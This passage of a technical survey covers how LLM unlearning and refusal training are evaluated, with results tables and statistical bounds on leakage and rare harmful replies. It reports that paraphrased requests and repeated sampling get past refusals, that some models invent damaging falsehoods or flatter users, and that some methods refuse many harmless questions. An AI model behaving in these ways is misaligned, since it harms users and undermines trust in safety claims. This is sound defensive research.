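The retain questions test whether unlearning has spread too far. They span 16 levels of distance from the topic, from Challenger's earlier flights to other space missions and accidents. The five most distant levels appear only in the test. Other questions resemble the forget set in form (how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) or share a word with it (the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench). The rest cover general knowledge.

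The table gives results for the Challenger topic in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with every method trained on SUITE. The middle columns show the percentage of facts the model still revealed, and the last column shows its accuracy on the retain questions. PDU treats unlearning as constrained optimisation, and JensUn is the predecessor of JensUn++.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any type | Retain accuracy |
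|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 8 | 68 | 96 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.5 |

After unlearning with RMU, the model revealed 8% of the facts in reply to direct questions and 96% in reply to reverse questions, so a test that used only direct questions would make RMU look successful. A likely reason is that the model had learned to react to the topic's name, which a reverse question doesn't contain because the name is the answer. In a related test, with training on direct questions only, the model malfunctioned whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, but not when it appeared as "challenger".

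The training questions matter as much as the method. After NPO training on direct questions alone, the model still revealed 92% of the facts when asked reverse questions. Adding reverse questions and a wider retain set to the training data reduced this to zero, but the same data barely improved RMU.

Differences between the better methods were larger when Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics one after another. JensUn++ left 3% of the facts recoverable by some type of question, compared with 14% for JensUn, 29% for NPO, 33% for PDU and 38% for gradient difference. None of JensUn++'s replies to questions about the removed topics were gibberish, compared with 25% for NPO and between 77% and 84% for the other three. The weakest area for JensUn++ was the facts closest to the removed topics, where its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 38.7%, although every other method lost more there.

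In a small Mistral model, JensUn did almost as well at forgetting, with 4% of facts recoverable against 3%, but 73% of its replies to forget questions were gibberish. Each topic has only 25 facts, so a single fact changes a score in the Challenger results by four percentage points. The team that designed SUITE also designed the winning method.

SUITE has no retrained reference model and counts a refusal as forgetting. Its varied questions show how widely a method suppresses a fact, but they can't show that the method has removed it from the weights. JensUn++ would count as behavioural refusal under Yoon and colleagues' proposed classification.

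### Unlearning harmful replies

Safety researchers have also applied unlearning to the harmful requests that refusal training usually handles. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reason that people can disguise a harmful request in many ways, but the answers they seek are much alike, so training against the answers might work better than training a model to recognise the requests.

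The experiments used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench for training and another 100 for testing. The training data paired each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful reply. It also included 1,000 harmless conversations, but no prompts designed to get round refusals. The paper's own method, Safe Unlearning, adds an NPO loss on the harmful replies to ordinary fine-tuning losses on the refusals and the harmless conversations. Circuit Breaker, which the paper also tests, pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction.

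The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 unseen requests. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. The disguised requests used ten hand-written templates, and the rewritten ones came from a second model that repeatedly revised the request. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probability to a set of harmful replies, and a value of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of one half. The last column gives the refusal rate on 250 harmless questions from XSTest.

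| Training | Harmful replies, plain request | Disguised | Rewritten | Perplexity of harmful replies | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 25% | 67.8% | 80% | 1.71 | 4.0% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 17% | 54.3% | 69% | 1.74 | 4.4% |
| DPO, large β | 0% | 24.1% | 48% | 2.2 | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 855,000 | 35.6% |
| RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 33,700 | 11.6% |
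| Circuit Breaker | 0% | 3.9% | 7% | 1,760,000 | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 15% | 589,000 | 29.6% |

Results for Mistral 7B were similar. The share of harmful replies to disguised requests fell from 74.2% to 27.3% after refusal fine-tuning and to 1.7% after Safe Unlearning.

The perplexities are consistent with refusal training changing little beyond the opening of a reply. An increase from 1.71 to 1.74 would make a 300-token harmful reply about 180 times less likely, and a change in the first few words could account for the whole drop. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of a typical token fell by a factor of more than 300,000. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a minority of extremely unlikely ones could cause much of the increase. Zhang and colleagues' examples include ordinary phrases such as "Here are some ways", where the probability of the first word fell from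 0.23 to less than one in ten billion.

The DPO results show that refusal training and unlearning are not sharply separated. With the same data and loss, a large β gave something closer to refusal training, while a small β made the harmful replies even less likely than Safe Unlearning did. The direction of this effect matches the KL-regularised optimum, where a smaller β permits larger changes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to refusal training, because developers of commercial models would use far more than 100 refusals. Safe Unlearning also trains on refusals, so its advantage comes from combining unlearning with refusal training. It refused 29.6% of the harmless questions, compared with 4.4% after refusal fine-tuning. Circuit Breaker struck a much better balance on this model between safety and answering harmless questions.

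Zhang and colleagues' main finding, which they call a ripple effect, is that training against instructions for theft also suppressed instructions for making a bomb. They also found that the model's internal representations of harmful replies cluster apart from those of harmless ones, and that harmful replies to different requests share steps and phrases. The ripple effect makes the method more useful as a defence, but it is also a reason to doubt that the model has lost the knowledge. The training data did not identify the facts needed to make a bomb. A general tendency to avoid text that resembles a harmful reply would explain the results more simply than the loss of many separate facts.

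Their test of related knowledge supports the same conclusion. They wrote 100 harmless questions close to the unlearned topics, such as how a city's water supply works. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. Developers would want this result, and it shows that much of the underlying information remained available in another context.

The effect was weaker where harm doesn't depend on specific knowledge. Requests for persuasive misinformation often succeeded, because there are many ways to invent a false claim. Zhang and colleagues also report failures on subtle discrimination and on requests whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. Someone still has to decide what the model should do in such cases, and a set of forbidden answers can't fully express that decision.

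### Refusals, falsehoods and what they reveal

A refusal has a practical advantage over most unlearned replies because users know they haven't received an answer and can look elsewhere or object. With a false answer, they have no such warning. When Peleg and colleagues asked about the singer in their benchmark, some models trained with gradient difference or NPO invented damaging claims about her. For a person who wanted private information removed, that could be worse than the original disclosure. Gibberish is less misleading than a false answer, but no more useful than a refusal.

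A consistent refusal shows where something is hidden. If a model discusses a public figure's career freely but declines every question about one illness, a reader may infer that the illness is real. A retrained model would be more likely to guess or say it didn't know. JensUn++ reduces this problem by using a less distinctive refusal, taken from the original model's replies to questions about nonexistent facts. Ordinary unlearning can also reveal what was hidden, by making the correct answer conspicuously improbable.

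Unlearning aims to remove information that refusal training only teaches a model to withhold, a difference that matters most when the model's weights are public. But the low leakage rates and high perplexities in these experiments show only that the output changed. Unlearning also produces more falsehoods than refusal training, and its added benefit is uncertain until a method passes tests of more than the model's output. For harmful requests, developers usually want a refusal, and they can combine refusal training with training against harmful replies, provided the model still answers harmless questions.

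The wording of a refusal also affects its honesty. "I can't help with that" is true whether or not the model still holds the information, but "I am unable to verify this information" suggests that the model doesn't know it, which is misleading if the information is still in the weights.

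## Measuring leakage by repeated sampling

The leakage rate in a batch of sampled replies is an estimate, and the true leakage probability may be higher. Scholten and colleagues (ICLR 2025) showed how to derive a guarantee from such a batch. For each prompt, an evaluator draws n independent replies, scores each one with a judge, and computes an upper confidence bound from the scores. The bound requires no assumptions about the model's output distribution.

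### Yes-or-no leakage

Suppose the judge scores each reply as either 0 or 1, and S of the n replies leak. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the leakage probability at which a count of S or lower would have a probability of only α. Here α is the accepted risk that the bound is too low, so α = 5% gives 95% confidence. The formula is

upper bound = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters a and b. If no reply leaks, the formula becomes much simpler. All n samples miss a leak of probability p with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to α gives

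upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

If none of 1,024 sampled replies leaks, the 95% upper bound on the leak probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/1024), or about 0.29%. One leak would raise the bound to 0.46%, and ten would raise it to 1.65%.

| Replies, none leaking | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 78% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00015% |

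When n is large, the 95% bound is close to 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million clean replies. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that generating and judging 80,000 replies from a model with one billion parameters took about 40 minutes. At that rate, three million replies to one prompt would take 25 hours, and a test of 400 prompts would take more than a year. Measuring very rare leaks therefore requires other methods, such as importance sampling, which draws unlikely replies more often and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

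The guarantee covers one prompt, one set of decoding settings and one judge. If the judge misses half of all leaks, the true probability could be twice the bound. The accepted risk also applies to each prompt separately, so in a test of 100 prompts at 99% confidence, one bound on average may be too low. To be 99% confident in all 100 bounds together, an evaluator could divide α by 100, which would raise the bound for 1,024 clean replies from 0.45% to 0.90%.

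### Graded leakage

Judges such as ROUGE-L give scores anywhere between 0 and 1. Let F(x) be the true probability that a reply scores x or less, and Fₙ(x) the fraction of the n sampled replies that do. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far apart the two can be. With confidence 1 − α, it gives

P(score > x) ≤ 1 − Fₙ(x) + ε, where ε = √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

and this holds for every threshold x at once. With 1,024 replies and 95% confidence, ε is 3.8%. So if no reply scores above 0.5, the chance that the next one will is at most 3.8%, a bound 13 times looser than Clopper–Pearson's 0.29%. It also tightens much more slowly, because ε shrinks with the square root of n. A bound of one in a million would take 1.5 trillion replies. An evaluator who cares about only one threshold, and chooses it in advance, would do better to count every reply above it as a leak and use the Clopper–Pearson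 bound.

Scholten and colleagues derive bounds on the mean and spread of the scores from the same inequality. The mean of a score between 0 and 1 equals one minus the area under F. They cut the range at points τ₀ = 0 to τ_K = 1 and use the lowest values of F that are consistent with the samples:

mean ≤ 1 − Σ (τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ) × (Fₙ(τᵢ) − ε)

Here ε is √( ln(2/α) / 2n ), slightly larger than before because it limits errors in both directions. If the cuts are fine enough, the bound is the sample mean plus ε. For 1,024 replies at 99% confidence, ε is 0.051.

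For the spread, let ηᵢ be the largest squared distance between any score in the i-th interval and any mean that the samples allow. Then

variance ≤ Σ ηᵢ × [F(τᵢ₊₁) − F(τᵢ)]

The true F is unknown, so the bound uses either Fₙ + ε or Fₙ − ε at each cut, whichever makes the total larger. The square root of the result is an upper bound on the standard deviation.

These bounds are meant for a final evaluation. During development, they suggest a quicker figure without a guarantee, the expectation-deviation (ED) score:

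ED = sample mean + ρ × sample standard deviation

In the unlearning experiments, ρ is 2. The standard deviation term penalises a model that is usually safe but occasionally leaks everything. A model that leaks completely in 1% of replies and not at all in the rest has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its ED score is about 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.21. A model whose replies all score 0.2 has about the same ED score.

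The ED score can mislead at higher leakage rates. With a yes-or-no judge, a model that leaks in half its replies scores 1.5, while one that leaks every time scores 1.0 because the judge's results don't vary. Any leakage probability between 20% and 100% scores worse than constant leakage. Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately is more informative.

### Results on unlearned models and chat models

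Scholten and colleagues applied the yes-or-no bound to a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. They judged each reply by whether it contained a keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the novels, but the upper bound on leakage exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

The experiments normally used 1,024 replies per question and 99% confidence. At that sample size, the bound exceeds 10% only when at least about 80 replies contain the keyword, so a cautious bound can't explain the result. Lucky guesses could explain some of it, because there was no model retrained without the novels to show how often the same words would appear anyway.

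The TOFU results are for Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, after it unlearned 10% of the dataset's fictitious authors. The table shows ROUGE-L scores, where higher values mean more overlap with the forgotten answers.

| Method | Greedy decoding | Mean of samples | Standard deviation | ED score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Gradient difference | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
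| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

They interpret the spread as evidence of substantial leakage, but these figures don't establish that. On average, the sampled replies overlapped slightly less with the forgotten answers than the greedy ones did. The ED scores are higher than the greedy scores because they include twice the standard deviation, and a standard deviation of 0.05 could come from harmless differences in wording.

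The paper's analysis of a single TOFU question is more convincing. The greedy score was the same for pairs of methods whose distributions over 1,024 replies clearly differed. The paper's own method, entropy optimization, narrows the distribution of replies to questions about the material to be forgotten.

The same approach works for refusals. Scholten and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, again sampled 1,024 replies per request, and used a classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful. All three models looked safer under greedy decoding than under sampling. For the request they examined in detail, each model's sampled replies were more harmful on average than its greedy reply.

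All these experiments used top-p at 0.9, so the bounds don't cover replies that begin with a token this setting excludes. Such replies could appear if a user or developer turned top-p off.

### leak@k

Someone who can repeat a question cares about the most revealing reply they are likely to get. Reisizadeh and colleagues proposed a measure of this in November 2025, and their paper later appeared at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference. They define

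leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, Sₖ)

where S₁ to Sₖ are the judge's scores for k independent replies. With a yes-or-no judge, this is the probability of at least one leak in k samples, 1 − (1 − p)^k. The published figures are averages over all the questions in a forget set.

An evaluator could draw k replies and record the highest score. The result would be right on average but noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, which is 200 in their main experiments, and average over every batch of k that could be chosen from those replies. If c of the n replies leak, the estimate is

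1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n, so the fraction is the share of batches that contain no leak. Each batch is itself a random sample of k replies from the model, and therefore the average over batches is unbiased. For graded scores, they sort the replies from the lowest score s₁ to the highest sₙ, set s₀ = 0, and compute

Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) × [1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)]

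The bracket is the share of batches in which the best reply scores at least sⱼ.

One of their examples asks for the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. In 500 replies from an unlearned model, two gave the price. The estimated leakage is 0.4% for one reply, but for 128 replies it is

1 − (372 × 371) / (500 × 499) ≈ 45%

Putting the observed rate of 0.4% directly into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 40%. Estimates made this way are too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so an overestimate of p raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

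Across 25 repeated evaluations of one model on TOFU, leak@128 averaged 0.830 with a standard deviation of 0.007. This precision comes from averaging over 400 questions. The estimate for a single question is much less precise, since one leak in 200 replies raises it from 0 to 64% for k = 128. A question with no leaks gets an estimate of 0, but 200 clean replies are also consistent with a leakage probability of 1.5% per reply, which would mean an 85% chance of at least one leak in 128 replies. Evaluations meant to give assurance about a particular secret should therefore also report a Clopper–Pearson bound.

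### The criticism of averages

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that Scholten and colleagues score each reply separately and then average, which hides how leakage grows with repeated sampling. In their results for NPO on TOFU, the model leaked the answers to 19% of the questions under greedy decoding. When they sampled at a temperature of 1 without top-p, the questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of replies, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate rose only from 19.0% to 20.5%, and the averages alone would suggest that sampling made almost no difference.

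The criticism is fair for the mean and the ED score, but not for the yes-or-no bound. That bound limits the leakage probability for a single question, which directly gives a limit for any number of replies. For example, after 1,024 replies without a leak, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a leak in 128 further replies is 31%. The leak@k score also averages, but over questions, so it can be low even when the model reveals a few answers almost every time.

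They also object to using ROUGE-L to score answers on TOFU, because it rewards copied phrasing. One reference answer was that an invented author "predominantly writes in Historical Fiction", and a reply that changed only the genre, to fantasy, still scored 0.8. They prefer an entailment judge, which checks whether a reader would infer the true answer from the reply. It scored the same reply 0.

### A model that guesses

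The next table shows entailment scores for the 400 forget questions in TOFU. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, and sampling used a temperature of 1 without top-p.

| Model | Greedy decoding | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.552 |

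Leakage rises steeply for every model, including the retrained reference, which scores 0.622 at k = 128. TOFU's questions are about fictitious authors, so this model can't have learned the answers from other data. Its score must come from lucky guesses, a lenient judge, or both.

Guessing is plausible because many of the questions, such as which genre someone writes in, have few reasonable answers. If the retrained model had a 16.9% chance of answering each question correctly, it would almost certainly get every one right at least once in 128 attempts. Its much lower score of 0.622 means that it guesses some answers easily and others hardly ever.

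A judge that seems accurate on single replies can be badly misleading at large k, because its errors also accumulate. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a batch of 128 harmless replies has a 72% chance of containing at least one that it counts as a leak. The original model was trained on these answers, but its greedy replies scored only 0.343, so either it had learned them poorly or the entailment judge rejected many correct replies. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the share of facts that a model knows.

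The unlearning methods look better when compared with the retrained reference than when judged by raw scores alone. At k = 128, the original model scores 0.264 above the reference. NPO eliminates about 53% of that gap and gradient difference about 19%. Training on the forget set still has some effect in both unlearned models, but a model that had never seen the answers would achieve most of NPO's score of 0.745.

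BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained reference at both values of k. A developer who only wants to limit leaks would count this as a success, but the model does not match a retrained one. Training may have pushed the model away from guesses that an uninformed model would make. Two newer methods, RULE and partial model collapse, score far lower, so they are even further from the reference on this measure.

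Matching the reference's average wouldn't be enough either, since two models could have the same score and leak on different questions. A question-by-question comparison would be more useful. For example, when asked what field an invented author's books covered, the retrained model answered psychology in the most revealing of its 128 replies. The NPO model gave the correct answer, leadership, in nearly the same words as the training data. A guess could explain the correct topic but probably not the wording.

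A model retrained without the BBC articles also answered the bus route question correctly. Within 128 replies, it gave the right answers to two more questions about the articles: how many jobs Vodafone planned to cut (11,000) and how much data hackers stole from a Russian weapons maker (100 gigabytes).

Guessing is an even greater problem on WMDP, where each question has four options. Eight random guesses will include the correct option 90% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the accuracy version of leak@k rose with k for RMU, but an RMU model that had lost the knowledge and chose almost at random would show the same rise.

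The test without answer options is better evidence. A language model judged the free-form replies, and RMU again leaked more as k increased. NPO stayed at 26% accuracy for every k and every decoding setting. When given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, and its free-form replies were often gibberish. Its accuracy therefore stayed flat because it had largely stopped answering.

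### Why top-p mattered more than temperature

Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated their tests at several temperatures and top-p values. On TOFU, leakage barely increased with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. When top-p was 1, which keeps the full distribution, leakage rose clearly with k even at a temperature of 0.2. Both settings affected leakage on the BBC articles, but top-p again had the larger effect.

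The definition of top-p explains much of this. At 0.2, it keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%. Sampling at this setting is therefore almost the same as greedy decoding, and changing the temperature has little effect.

A low temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but never excludes them. A temperature of 0.2 raises every probability to the fifth power before rescaling, so a token half as likely as the most likely token becomes 1/32 as likely, and one a tenth as likely becomes 1/100,000 as likely. The leaks that still appeared at this temperature probably came from answers that were nearly as likely as the model's top answer.

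The finding also depends on the range of values tested. A top-p of 0.2 is an extreme setting, and the 0.9 that Scholten and colleagues used is much closer to sampling from the full distribution. Answer quality on the retain set changed little across the settings, so a company that controls its own decoding could suppress leaks by lowering top-p, though users would get less varied replies.

### Sampling prompts as well as replies

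A bound for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, therefore sample both prompts and replies. A second language model rewrites the original question in several ways, the unlearned model gives several replies to each version, and the evaluator computes the same kinds of bounds from all the scores together.

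Their example comes from a Llama 2 7B model trained with NPO to forget 5% of TOFU. The training question asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on "08/09/1956", and the model gave a wrong name, Rashed Al-Kuwaiti. When they asked for the "complete name of the imaginary author" born there on 8th September 1956, it gave the correct name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The rephrased question spells out the date much as the stored answer does, which may have helped.

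Many rewordings reveal nothing, and including them would dilute the result. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep a rewording only if the replies to it are, on average, at least as probable under the model as the replies to the original question. They chose this filter because confident replies tended to leak more. For most TOFU questions, the correlation between the log-probability of the replies and the upper bound on mean leakage was between 0.6 and 0.8.

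On the Harry Potter model that Scholten and colleagues had tested, the new procedure found questions with leakage above 0.6 that sampling replies alone had not identified as high-risk. Part of this increase is deliberate, because the filter favours prompts on which the model is likely to leak. The procedure is a stress test and doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see a leak.

Many replies to a few prompts are weaker evidence about overall leakage than the same number of replies to different prompts. Suppose 5% of all rewordings always produce the secret and the rest never do. If an evaluator samples 100 replies to each of ten rewordings, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten produces the secret. All 1,000 replies would then be clean, giving a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on leakage, while the true rate across rewordings is 5%. The bound is valid for the ten rewordings tested,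 but a claim about rewordings in general requires many more prompts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure already takes a lot of computation and needs more as forget sets grow.

### Refusals that change between samples

Refusals also vary from one sample to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 undisguised harmful requests to four chat models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a new seed normally gives a new sample. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

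Between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies, depending on the model. Labels were less consistent at higher temperatures. Across the five replies at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of requests had mixed labels, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Yet the average rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, so here too the average would not have shown the drop in consistency.

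Greedy decoding should give identical replies whatever the seed. In practice, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Larsen suggests the likely cause is small rounding differences when the hardware processes requests in batches. The judge was also inconsistent. Qwen's greedy replies received mixed labels on 81 requests, at least 9 of them because the judge labeled identical texts differently.

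Many of the changes were also less serious than a switch from refusing to complying. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests had mixed labels, but the figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were that inconsistent. Much of the instability therefore seems to occur where it is unclear what the model should do.

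The share of requests with mixed labels also depends on the number of samples per request. In 20 samples, a request with a 5% chance of compliance has a 64% chance of producing at least one compliant reply, while one with a 1% chance will usually produce none and so appear stable.

Larsen's recommended minimum sample sizes are large enough to find a model's usual response but too small to show that harmful replies are rare, which matters most for safety. For Llama, a single reply had the same label as the majority of the 20 replies in 92.5% of cases. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three replies and 97.8% with ten, so Larsen recommends at least three samples for benchmarks and at least ten for decisions about deployment. But a request that gets 12 refusals and 8 harmful answers has a majority label of refusal, and three refusals in a row are consistent with a compliance probability as high as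 63%. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%, a tester would need 299 refusals in a row.

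## Estimating harmful outputs too rare to observe

A model can refuse a request 299 times in a row and still comply in the next 10,000 replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens. They sent five open chat models 313 undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for refusals. For each request, they generated one greedy reply and 10,000 samples at temperature 1. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1, and they counted replies scoring at least 0.75 as harmful.

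| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are the percentage of requests that drew at least one harmful reply, so a model with a high figure may still refuse almost every time. The number of samples per request also affects which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5 7B when there were few samples per request, but more when there were over 1,000.

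Mistakes by the judge also accumulate over 10,000 replies, but the result for Olmo limits how much they can explain. If all of Olmo's failures were judging errors, the error rate would be about 2 in 100,000, and the same rate would account for only 17.9 of the 74 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's.

If a model replies harmfully to a certain kind of request once in a million times, ten thousand sampled replies will usually include no harmful ones. But a service that receives a million such requests a day should expect about one harmful reply daily.

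### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. The evaluator draws replies from a variant of the model that fails more often, then weights each harmful reply to correct for the change. Let π(y|x) be the probability of reply y under the original model and q(y|x) its probability under the variant, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge finds y harmful and 0 otherwise. With k replies from the variant, the estimate of the harmful-reply probability p is

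(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × π(yᵢ|x) / q(yᵢ|x)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If the variant produces some reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a reply. Averaged over everything the variant could produce, q cancels:

Σ q(y|x) × h(y) × π(y|x) / q(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) × h(y) = p

The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that the variant gives some probability to every harmful reply the original can produce. Angell and colleagues state this condition for all replies, not just harmful ones. Two softmax models meet it automatically, but applying top-p to the variant could break it by excluding tokens that the original might choose.

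Here is an invented example with two possible harmful replies, A and B.

| Reply | Original model | Variant | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.08 | 0.00025 |
| All harmless replies | 0.9999 | 0.76 | Not needed |

The true value of p is 0.0001. A hundred samples from the original model would have only a 1% chance of containing a harmful reply. If a hundred samples from the variant contain A 16 times and B 8 times, the estimate is (16 × 0.0005 + 8 × 0.00025) / 100 = 0.0001. The counts will vary, but the typical error is only about 19% of p. An evaluator would need about 286,000 samples from the original model to be equally precise.

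Angell and colleagues report a much smaller saving, 10 to 20 times fewer samples, though this was enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The saving is probably smaller because real replies are long. The ratio for a reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so if two models differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens, the ratio changes by a factor of about 17,000. A few replies with large ratios can then dominate the estimate. The ideal variant would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original does. Every ratio would then equal p and a single sample would give the exact answer, but sampling from such a variant is generally infeasible.

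An estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign of it. Suppose the original model has a third harmful reply, with a probability of 0.0003, that the variant produces only once in 100,000 samples. The true value of p is now 0.0004. In 99.9% of batches of a hundred, this reply doesn't appear and the estimate stays near 0.0001, a quarter of the true value. In the remaining batches, its ratio of 30 raises the estimate to about 0.3. The estimate is correct on average over all batches, but it is almost never close to the true value in a single batch.

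Overestimates are easier to guard against. The estimate is never negative and equals the true probability on average, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of runs. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. A comparable upper bound requires further assumptions about the ratios.

To check their method, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 samples of the variant with the rates in 10,000 ordinary samples, and most agreed closely. The rates from ordinary samples are also uncertain. For example, ten harmful replies in 10,000 give a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison omits requests with no harmful reply among the ordinary samples, so it does not test the smallest estimates, one of which was five in a trillion.

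Harmless questions can lead a model to flatter users by telling them what they want to hear, or to invent facts. The method also worked for these two faults. On 20 leading questions for each, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers couldn't use it on a closed model.

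### How much the wording matters

Even a precise estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to other wordings. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok 3, for 25 paraphrases of each of 313 requests, without telling it to look for wordings that would get past refusals. It declined to paraphrase four of the requests. The paraphrases often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest paraphrase.

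The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers drew fresh samples to check the differences and found that they were real. They used a subset of 100 requests and drew 100 ordinary samples per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the riskiest paraphrases. The figures rose from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

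### Lower bounds from the tree of replies

An importance-sampling estimate can be higher or lower than the true probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a lower bound on the true probability. It treats the possible replies to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The model's token probabilities give the exact probability of reaching any point in the tree.

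Their algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and judges each partial reply. When it finds a harmful one, it adds the probability of that branch to a running total and stops exploring it. If it finds two harmful branches with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.00005, for instance, then p is at least 0.00025. The branches don't overlap, so the total can never exceed p. A poor search gives a lower total, but it is still a valid lower bound, and further searching can only raise it. Unlike a Clopper–Pearson bound, this one has no confidence level, because it doesn't depend on random sampling.

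Such a lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If the search finds no harmful replies, the bound is zero, which holds for every model, and harmful replies may still lie in branches the algorithm didn't explore. Proving safety would require finding harmless replies whose probabilities add up to nearly 100%. This could work for a loose limit, since a fixed refusal with a probability of 99% leaves at most 1% for harmful replies. But showing that p is below one in a million would require harmless replies with a combined probability of more than 99.9999%, and a 100-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 contributes only about 0.003%.

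Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. Ordinary sampling found no harmful replies within that budget, so its Clopper–Pearson lower bound was always zero. The tree search almost always produced a positive bound. For three requests to Llama, the best lower bounds ranged from 4 in 100 million to 1.3 in a million. The highest guarantees that, on average, at least one reply in about 750,000 is harmful. The best bound for Phi-4 was one in 33 trillion. A probability that small would be irrelevant in practice, but the true probability could be far higher.

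The 1,000-token budget makes ordinary sampling look worse than it is, because it allowed only about 11 to 95 replies. The corresponding upper bounds on p were between 4% and 28%, leaving a very wide range of possible values.

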